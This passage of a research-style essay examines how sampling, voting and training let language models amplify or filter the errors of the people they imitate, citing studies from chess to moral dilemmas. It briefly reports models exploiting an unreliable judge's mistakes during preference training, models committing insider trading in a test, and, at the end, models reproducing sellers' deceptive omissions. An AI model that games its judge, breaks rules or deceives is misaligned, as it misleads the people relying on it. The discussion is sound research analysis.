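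Astrologers also keep to their subject, which may be why GPT-4 listed the traits of Virgos as if they were facts. Selection works only if people write about a subject because they know about it, and not just because it interests them.

Institutions sometimes arrange for specialists to cover only the subjects they know. Cunningham gives the example of a training set of medical scans in which paediatric radiologists label the children's scans and veterinary radiologists label the animals'. Because someone qualified labels each scan, a model trained on all of them could outperform any single radiologist. This division of work has the same effect as α in the knowledge graph, and nobody has to judge the limits of their own knowledge.

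The simulated experts all used the same plain sentences, so the topic was the model's only clue to who tended to be right. In real text, vocabulary and style also hint at how much the author knows. Cunningham quotes the blogger ryxcommar, who observed that a more intelligent question to ChatGPT gets a more intelligent answer. A question in a specialist's vocabulary might therefore lead the model to follow a well-informed minority, although the same kind of clue could lead it to follow dishonest writers.

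All of this is difficult to check by questioning a finished chatbot. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), models trained only to predict text may repeat the factual errors in it, but later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

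## From single choices to long answers, 2022 to 2026

The theory so far treats an answer as a single choice, such as one chess move or one name at the end of a short sentence. But a model solving a math problem writes hundreds of tokens, each of which affects what can sensibly come next. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting sequence may not give the most common answer.

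### A vote on each word

Suppose a hundred people direct a visitor to the station. Of these, 44 say "left, then right", which is correct, 28 say "right, then left", and 28 say "right, then right". The correct directions are the most common, but 56 people begin with "right", so greedy decoding begins with "right" and can no longer reach the correct answer.

Lowering the temperature has the same effect more gradually. The alternative is to raise the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescale, which gives the *power distribution*. A power of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, and a power of 4 to 0.25. The table shows how often a model that has learned these frequencies gives the correct directions.

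| Power | Sharpening each word in turn | Sharpening whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (learned probabilities) | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 38% | 55% |
| 4 | 28% | 75% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution, and give a similar two-word example. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a word and then raises the sum to a power, so it favours openings with many mediocre continuations. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer to the power before adding, so it favours openings with a few very likely answers.

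*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves that greedy decoding finds a complete answer if that answer has a probability above one half. Each next word of the answer must then also have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely word at that step, so greedy decoding picks it.

Long answers rarely meet this condition. In Karan and Du's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote about 600 tokens per answer to competition mathematics problems. A text of that length has a probability above one half only if the model gives its tokens an average probability of about 99.9%. Even demonstrators who made no mistakes would not write so predictably. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a mathematical question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, wording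 or just punctuation. In a count of exact texts, nearly every text would appear only once.

### Counting final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a way to compare long solutions by counting only their final answers. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning, samples many solutions to the same problem, and keeps the most common final answer. On all four language models in the study, this beat greedy decoding of a single solution across all tasks. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), gives the usual explanation that many different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers.

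This is denoising applied to a model's own samples. If each answer in the data came from one person and the model has learned the mixture exactly, drawing a complete answer at temperature 1 is equivalent to picking a demonstrator at random and copying one of their answers. Forty samples then amount to a poll of forty people, which can beat the best of them for the same reason that Condorcet's jury can.

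The poll also fails for the same reason. If more solutions reach one particular wrong answer than the correct one, drawing more samples only makes that wrong answer more certain to win.

Self-consistency also needs answers that are easy to compare and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A fundraising appeal has no final answer to extract, and no two drafts will be the same, so the method can't make a model more persuasive unless someone first reduces persuasion to a choice between a few options.

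### Trusting the model's own probabilities

A model can instead compare whole texts by the probability it assigns to them. Huang and colleagues use this idea to explain how self-improvement can work, in which a model gets better by training on its own answers without outside feedback. Such training cannot add information. But the model can easily calculate the probability of a given text, whereas finding the most probable text has no known efficient solution in the worst case. A model may therefore contain better answers than it usually gives. Huang and colleagues call bringing them out *sharpening*.

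Their simplest method draws multiple answers at temperature 1 and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. A second stage trains the model to give the kept answers at the first attempt. With 50 draws, selection beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many but not all. After the second stage, one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, was more accurate than under greedy decoding by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school arithmetic problems. The team had chosen combinations where selection already worked well. All the models had also been through later training, so the experiment is evidence about sampling rather than imitation.

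Sharpening also takes many draws from the model when the best answer is rare. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of draws must, in general, grow in proportion to one divided by the probability of the most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the model needs roughly a million draws to find the answer.

Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of draws increased. One cause was that the probabilities from Llama-3.2-3B, a weak model, were a poor guide to which answers were correct. The other was a bias towards short answers, because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on arithmetic because selection favoured answers that left out the reasoning.

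Counting final answers generally brought larger gains than choosing the most probable text, perhaps partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose people express a correct answer in 40 different ways, each with a probability of 1%, and a common misconception in one stock phrase with a probability of 10%. The correct answer wins a count of final answers by 40% to 10%, but the stock phrase is the most probable text. Raising each text's probability to the power of 4 gives the stock phrase 250 times the weight of all 40 correct versions together. Sharpening whole texts can therefore strengthen a minority's misconception if the minority always words it the same way.

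Nobody can sample exactly from the power distribution of a real model, because the rescaling would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a program that writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. The new version generally replaces the old one if it is more probable, and sometimes does even if it is less probable. At a power of 4, a version half as probable has about a 1 in 16 chance of replacing the old one, ignoring a correction for how easily each version arises from the other. The program extends the draft 192 tokens at a time and tries ten rewrites at each stage, so it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

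The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The last row gives the results for a copy of the model after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
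| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening whole answers helped, but sharpening each token produced most of the gain. On mathematics, reinforcement learning added 28.9 percentage points. Low temperature, which sharpens each token, added 19.4 without any other change, and power sampling, which sharpens whole answers, added another 5.8. The first word can lead away from the best answer, but apparently not often enough on these problems to make low temperature useless.

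The advantage disappeared on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on a difficult American school competition. The model solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems with power sampling and 13.33% with greedy decoding. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.00% with power sampling and 11.11% with greedy decoding. Compared with standard sampling, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable even though it doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence that has already occurred three times is likely to occur again.

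When sharpening changes an answer, it does so in only a few places. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the difference between the power distribution and the model's ordinary one to a few points where the model is uncertain what to write next. Similarly, most of the chess models' gain from low temperature came from a few positions in each game.

### Training on the majority's answer

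Self-consistency leaves the model as it was, so the next question needs a new poll. Zuo and colleagues made the result permanent in 2025 with *test-time reinforcement learning*. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each solution then earns

reward = 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise

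and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely. No one checks whether the label is correct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is reliable in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They separate two kinds of error. The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the answer the model most often gives, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, suppose that the model is right with a probability that differs from one half by at least γ, and that it answers m times. Then

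- if the model is usually right, the label is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2mγ²)
- if the model is usually wrong, the label is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²).

As in Condorcet's theorem, larger samples reduce bad luck but make a wrong majority more secure.

Wang and colleagues' training method makes more cautious changes when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It does not correct wrong majorities. They explain that detecting these generally requires outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks exactly like a confident right one. If a model gives a popular but false answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, successful training of this kind will make it give that answer nearly every time.

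Improved scores after such training do not prove that the majorities were right, either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, which suggests that part of the gain may come from the training process rather than the labels.

### One slip in a long recording

All these methods start from a model that has already learned something useful from its demonstrators, but on long tasks, noisy recordings may prevent that learning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who would perform well but, at each step, takes the intended action only with probability 1 − η and a random one with probability η. The learner has to match the expert as they would act without the random actions.

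The difficulty depends on how the learner gets its data. If it has only a fixed set of recordings, their bound on the number it needs contains the factor

(1 − η)^(−(H + 2))

where H is the number of steps in the task. They also construct tasks in which no method can avoid this exponential growth. At 20% noise, the factor is about 15 for a task of 10 steps, 1,600 for 31 steps and nearly 8 billion for 100 steps. It starts to matter once the noise exceeds about 1/H, which means roughly one slip per recording.

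The learner can do far better if it attempts the task itself and asks the expert, who still makes mistakes, what to do in each situation it reaches. The number of attempts needed then grows at most with the square of H, so a task ten times as long needs at most about a hundred times as many attempts.

Their experiment shows why. A small network had to add 31 numbers and write down each running total, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its recordings were free of errors, so a network trained on 3 million of them saw fewer than 9,000 clean ones and never learned the task.

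When the learner made its own attempts, it did not have to wait for a recording without errors. The teacher's first total was right about 83% of the time, so a learner that always chose the most common total soon got the first one right. The teacher's advice about the second total then became useful, and the same process continued along the chain. Each step filtered out a single demonstrator's random slips, as in Proposition 3, and the network reached perfect accuracy.

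Ordinary *on-policy distillation*, an established way of asking the teacher, also failed when the teacher was noisy. The learner samples its attempts at temperature 1, and these random choices led it into errors, after which the teacher's advice was worthless. Only the versions that made greedy attempts succeeded.

Sriraman and colleagues found a similar difference with language models on school arithmetic problems. Their teacher solved about 60% of the test problems at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where sampling noise hid what it knew. They ran it at temperature 4. A student that copied the teacher's recorded outputs fell below its starting accuracy of 9%, while a student that queried the teacher along the student's own greedy attempts rose above it.

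These figures assume the noise is random. When the learner does not know what the noise looks like, the guarantee requires η(1 + ρ) to be below 1, where ρ is the largest share of the noise that falls on any one action. With 60% noise, this holds as long as each wrong action receives less than two thirds of it. Above that, a wrong action can appear more than 40% of the time, which is more often than the right one. Greedy decoding of a chess move also fails when a wrong move is more common than the right one, so asking the demonstrator more questions does not remove a shared error.

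### What chess leaves out

The ChessFormers learned from fixed recordings full of blunders and still beat the players who made those blunders. This does not contradict the theorem, because beating the players as they actually played is much easier than matching what they would achieve without mistakes.

A model can also learn from the part of a chess game that follows a mistake. A player who loses a knight still chooses sensible moves afterwards, and the moves so far completely determine the new position. In the addition task, everything after the first error was noise. A long proof is probably somewhere in between, since a false step can make all later steps worthless even if each follows correctly from the one before.

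Success in chess is also limited grounds for optimism about other tasks, because it depends on which situations the training data covers. A model that plays a long run of good moves reaches positions that its demonstrators hardly ever reached, so it has to rely on similar positions from ordinary games. Chess offers plenty of those, but there may be far fewer similar examples for a long proof or a fraud that someone has to keep consistent for months.

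Querying the demonstrators would help, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the internet's text how they would continue a model's half-finished paragraph. Companies can ask paid experts or another model instead, which already goes beyond learning from recordings.

### Correcting the demonstrations

Another option is to improve the demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tried this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They had small language models write unreliable demonstrations for larger ones in mathematics, database programming and following instructions safely. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones in all four pairings, but did much worse than when trained on correct demonstrations.

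Part of this gain is unrelated to cancelling errors. The larger models had been trained on a great deal of text before the experiment, and the demonstrations may mainly have shown them which task to perform. Ye and colleagues describe the errors in this kind of data as mostly systematic, and the larger models learned to imitate those errors.

After training a model on demonstrations, companies usually train it on preferences, in which a judge compares two answers and the model learns to favour the preferred one. Ye and colleagues tested a common version, direct preference optimisation, with judges as unreliable as the demonstrators, and found little or no improvement. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when they let it change freely, and could not unlearn the errors it had copied when they held it close to its starting point.

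Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same comparisons to edit the training data:

1. Train a model on the unreliable demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative to each demonstration.
3. Ask the judge which of the two is better, and replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the alternative.
4. Train a new model on the revised data, and repeat.

Refinement beat preference training in all four pairings, and again in a test where people wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons under time pressure. When the demonstrations and judges were reliable, preference training worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

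Unlike a vote, refinement lets the judge choose a rare answer over a common one, but this helps only if the judge can tell which is better. In the experiments with language models, the judge was built on the same small model as the demonstrator, so the two probably shared some weaknesses, and a mistake that neither can detect will stay in the data.

### Proofs and the training behind them

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had managed to prove. These systems clearly went beyond human demonstrators, but their proofs are poor evidence about imitation. Karan and Du describe reinforcement learning, usually with a reward from an automatic check of the answer, as the dominant way to improve reasoning in language models. They credit it with much of the leading models' ability.

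Such a check adds information that no demonstrator supplied. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 1% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. A majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer, and training on the majority answer will make the correct one even rarer. But in 100 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of reaching the correct answer at least once, and a checker can reward it each time it does. Repeated training can then lead the model to give the correct answer often, even if nearly all the demonstrators were wrong.

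There is a serious case for giving imitation more of the credit. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, summarises growing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Karan and Du cite studies in which models solved more problems before this training than after it, given enough attempts at each, because the training had reduced the variety of their answers. In their own tests, the trained model's solutions were mostly ones to which the original model already assigned high probability.

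Those comparisons used test problems with known answers, and mostly small models. For an open problem, the imitator would have to give a correct proof a high enough probability for it to turn up among the samples, and a reader or a proof checker would still have to pick it out from the failed attempts. A fair test of imitation would be to take one of the 2026 systems as it was before any training beyond imitation and check whether sampling or voting alone could produce the proof.

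## Shared errors: when the common choice is the wrong one, 2017 to 2026

Low temperature helped the model of the five chess players because no two of them made the same blunder. Suppose instead that all five make the same one. Each still plays the good move 40% of the time and the blunder 60%, so the mixture has the same proportions. At temperature 0.5 we square both shares, which gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the good move's share falls to 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. The model is then worse than any of the players it copied, and with greedy decoding it never plays the good move at all.

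In-between cases are possible too. In this table some of the five share a blunder and each of the others has a private one.

| Players who share a blunder | Its share of the mixture | Good move at temperature 0.5 | Good move under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% each | 69% | 100% |
| Two | 24% | 61% | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 50% | 100% |
| Four | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| Five | 60% | 31% | 0% |

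Greedy decoding picks the output the model considers most likely. If the model imitates people accurately, this gives the right answer even when many of them make the same mistake, as long as the right answer is still the most common. Once a wrong answer becomes the most common, greedy decoding picks it every time. Condorcet's jury theorem has a similar threshold: if independent jurors are each right less than half the time, a larger jury's majority vote is more likely to be wrong.

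If each blunder scores a point, every player averages 0.6 and the greedy model scores 1, so the model transcends the players on this measure. It amplifies the rate of the error but not its degree, because it loses the same piece in the same way as the players did. Voting can only pick from options that people already choose, and it tends to drop the most extreme ones, which are usually rare. If estate agents overstate the size of a flat by 5% in most adverts and by 30% in a few, a greedy model trained on those adverts overstates it by 5% every time.

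Long texts are a partial exception, like the run of ten good moves in chess. An agent who exaggerates in 60% of sentences, each independently of the others, will exaggerate in every sentence of a ten-sentence advert about once in 165 times, while a greedy copy will do so every time.

Lowering the temperature also makes a model repeat uncommon mistakes less often. If people make a certain mistake 30% of the time and all make the same sensible choice the rest of the time, a model at temperature 0.5 makes the mistake about 16% of the time, and a greedy model never does.

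### Who is cooking?

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured amplification in programs that label photographs. One program labelled the activity in a picture and who was doing it. The researchers used about 60,000 web pictures of 212 activities, split between training and testing. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the program identified the cook as a man in only 16% of the new ones.

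When an activity leaned towards one gender in the training data, the program's labels leaned further that way, by an average of 5 percentage points. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities where one gender made up at least 70% of the people. Men were 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data but only 12% in the program's labels. A second program, which labelled objects, increased the lean by an average of 3.6 points. Despite these average increases, the lean grew for only about 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

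The programs score every combination of labels and output the one with the highest score, which is greedy decoding. If a picture shows the cook's face, the program can use it to identify the cook's gender. If it shows only a pair of hands over a pan, the program has to rely mostly on its data, in which most cooks are women. If it guessed "woman" for this reason in half of the cooking pictures and read the other half correctly, men's share would drop from 33% to 16 or 17%, close to the real figure.

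Zhao and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. Without retraining the programs, they changed how the programs chose labels, pushing the proportions over the whole set of pictures to within 5 points of those in the training data. This removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. A good part of the amplification therefore came from the choice rule rather than from what the programs had learned. But the study compared the programs only with the pooled data. Nobody measured the separate sources of the pictures, so we can't tell whether the programs were more lopsided than the most lopsided source.

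### Seven years of bad luck

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models for shared errors. It used 817 questions, in areas such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The questions were meant to draw out *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that are likely in the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

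The models answered by greedy decoding, and people judged the answers. Larger models were generally less truthful, which was surprising because they did better on most other tests.

| GPT-3 version (parameters) | True answers | Informative answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
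| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The scoring counts "No comment" as true, so a model can score well while giving little information. The last column shows that the largest version gave true and informative answers slightly more often than the smallest, so part of the decline in truthfulness reflects how much information the models gave. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So the larger models had probably learned the popular errors more thoroughly.

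TruthfulQA is good evidence that imitation preserves shared errors, but it does not show that the models repeated them more often than people do. The human score of 94% comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, and people who write web pages may do much worse. The team had also discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so GPT-3's low score is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

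The decline with size reversed in results that Lin and colleagues added later, where newer models were more truthful and the largest ones did better than smaller ones. Some of the newer models had been trained on human preferences or given access to a web browser, and one had learned from text with a larger share of scientific sources. The most useful comparison involves an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always saw a prompt asking for helpful, honest answers. Without that training, the model still became less truthful with size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a review of tasks on which larger models do worse, accordingly lists TruthfulQA as a case of unwanted imitation.

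### Moral advice and the effect of later training

Post-training can also strengthen a human bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Four chatbot models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, and did so more than the people. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same bias, the second in everyday quarrels from the online forum Reddit.

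The bias was very strong on some questions. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

The models had a second bias, towards answering "no". When the researchers reversed the wording of the Reddit dilemmas, people's judgments shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People showed little of this bias, so the models' bias is hard to explain as an amplified human error.

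People lean towards inaction and chatbots lean further, but Cheung and colleagues' fourth study suggests that chatbots don't get this stronger omission bias from copying people. It compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots, although this comparison covers only one family of models. They also compare models with the typical participant, so we don't know whether even the chatbots have a stronger omission bias than the most cautious people.

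Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, suggest that pretraining, the imitation stage, shapes a model's cognitive biases more than finetuning does. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on the two models' instruction data, the examples of requests and good answers that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

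The biases were often hard to see before the instruction stage. One example is *belief bias*, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On one test of it, scored from −1 to 1, T5 rose from −0.03 to 0.50 with its original instruction training, while OLMo fell from 0.04 to −0.32, the reverse of the human bias. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. If so, the pretrained Llama's lack of omission bias does not rule out imitation as a cause. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern comes from errors in human writing.

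More recent tests show large differences between models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, prepared two versions each of 218 dilemmas. In one version of a typical dilemma, a friend is waiting for your word before putting down an injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless you intervene. Someone who answers "no" both times chooses inaction whether it means the deer lives or dies. Gemma-3-12B did this in 55.0% of the dilemmas and chose action both times in 0.9%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 6.3% and 22.7%.

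In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. This bias does not follow the early TruthfulQA pattern, in which larger models copied people's errors more often. The team chose dilemmas that were likely to expose the bias and did not test people on them, so these rates can't be compared with human ones.

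Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, analysed 1.35 million answers from ten recent models and separated several causes of the yes–no bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the printed options. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning switched off looked almost unbiased, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed. Much of what looks like a moral bias may depend on how the question asks for an answer. Huang ran every trial at temperature 1, so low temperature cannot be responsible.

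*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied the temperature in a test where models could commit insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of 300 runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6. For Qwen3 235B, the rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Lowering the temperature reduced misconduct in these two models, as expected when misconduct is not the most common choice. A third model, from Mistral, broke the rules consistently.

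DeepSeek's figures do not fit a single choice between trading and not trading. If the model made only that choice, an option with more than half the probability at temperature 0.6 would be chosen every time at temperature 0. But models write a long text before they act, and picking the most likely word at each step can lead away from the most common outcome, as it did with the directions to the station. The frequency of a fault is therefore not enough to predict reliably how low temperature will affect it.

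### Similar answers and common mistakes

Sharpening reduces variety even when no answer is wrong. If 30% of people compare time to a river and the rest are spread across a hundred other images, a model that always picks the most common image will always write about a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested language models on open-ended requests and reported that each model repeated itself and that different models gave similar answers.

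Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. The earlier paper's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where it reported that the models' answers fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found this description wrong. They also objected to the paper's use of answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They do not settle whether the effect is real.

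Human answers make a better baseline, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared them with answers from 23 models in 13 languages. The models' answers were significantly more alike than people's in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models restores some variety. The paper concludes that neither English-heavy training text nor reinforcement learning can be the only cause. Results from 13 languages are good evidence against the first explanation, but comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test of the second.

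Polling several models does not help when they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions in one collection of tests, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key might explain a little of this, since good models would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer, but such mistakes are unlikely to affect 22% of a test.

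*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, well short of transcendence, since the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify that model.

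The models may share errors because of the human writing they all learned from, but also because they share training methods or learn from each other's output. Some wrong options would also look right to almost any reader.

### Which falsehoods survive training

Isolating the effect of imitation requires controlling the errors in the training text. Krestnikov did this with the mathematical problems described earlier, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Under greedy decoding, the models did better after training on random errors than on errors that followed a consistent false rule, but that could simply be because random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so each is less common than the correct one.

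Krestnikov therefore used a second measure, which adds up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in the training text would score 50%, no matter how many forms the errors took. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% after training on random errors and 48.8% after training on the false rule. The false-rule score rose to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

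Training thus filtered out some of the random errors, but not the consistent ones, before any sampling rule applied. The filtering was modest, and on these problems it appeared only in the largest of the four original model sizes. A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gives 87.4% for random errors and greatly exaggerates the effect. Krestnikov withdrew several earlier conclusions that relied on that test.

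Changing the proportions of true and false solutions made the contrast clearer. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the training solutions but received 36.1% of the probability. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. Picking the likelier of two solutions is close to greedy decoding, so this is a controlled case of a shared error becoming more frequent in a model's choices than in its training text.

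The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which is about chance.

However, a consistent error does not always become more probable than the truth. When one false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution kept 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Whether a model can predict the error seems to matter more. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, all the wrong answers came from the same set of possibilities but were chosen in different ways in the training text. When the choice was random, the correct solution kept about 55% to 57% of the probability.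 When the choice depended on a single digit in the problem, which a model can learn to use, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%.

Even then, the correct solution remained more likely than the wrong one that fit the pattern. The lower share may mean only that the models had become less sure of the correct solution. Still, the experiment suggests that an error can persist even if it isn't the same every time, as long as it follows a pattern.

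Most popular misconceptions are predictable errors. Many people give the same wrong answer, and it often fits with their other beliefs. The experiments used small models with no later training, so they provide little evidence of how often a finished chatbot repeats a misconception. They do suggest that adding more text of the same kind will not remove the misconception.

### Learning whom to follow

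There is a good reply to all this. A language model can use the style of a text, as well as its subject, to follow the better-informed writers. Suppose 70% of the people who write about a topic hold a misconception and the other 30% know better. If the informed writers cite a source in 80% of their texts and the others in 20%, then the informed writers' share of the texts with a source is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

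Greedy decoding therefore gives the correct answer after a prompt that cites a source, even though most writers on the topic are wrong. Krestnikov cites earlier studies which found that models' truthfulness depended on the kinds of "personas" in their training text, and that models that had learned conflicting claims favoured the more formal source.

TruthfulQA is a rough test of how far this goes. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 several prompts, including a "helpful" one that encouraged truthful answers and a "harmful" one that discouraged them.

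| Prompt | True answers | Informative answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Standard | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Depending on the prompt, the same model gave true answers to anywhere from an eighth to more than half of the questions. But the helpful prompt mainly made its answers less informative. The share that were both true and informative was only about 3 percentage points higher than with the standard prompt. GPT-3 could apparently avoid a popular error much more easily than it could give the right answer.

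Clues about reliability can also mislead. A model that treats formal writing as reliable will treat a formally written falsehood as reliable too, whether its author is mistaken or lying. Krestnikov's experiment with the single digit shows that a model that can learn when a text is likely to be right can use the same ability to learn which error to expect.

Post-training can make a model answer like a careful writer without a special prompt, which probably explains much of the progress on popular misconceptions since 2021. But post-training relies on raters or checkers who can recognise the right answer. If they share the misconception, or simply like cautious advice, their ratings can reinforce the fault, as seems to have happened with omission bias. Identifying the best-informed writers does not help either if they are all wrong in the same way, as Goldberg's psychologists partly were.

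## Whether deception in the data is strengthened or washed out

The clues that let a model follow well-informed writers can also lead it to follow liars. A lie and a popular misconception may read the same, but people who repeat a misconception usually believe it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition covers programs without assuming that they have beliefs or intentions. Pooling has different effects on how often a model deceives and how well.

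### Silence and stories

Sampling at a low temperature makes a model less likely to reproduce a deception that is rare in its data and more likely to reproduce one that is common. Suppose sellers of used cars all know about a certain defect, and 10% of them leave it out of their adverts. A model that imitates them faithfully also leaves it out 10% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 1% of the time at temperature 0.5, and never with greedy decoding. If 60% of sellers leave it out, the model does so 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always with greedy decoding.

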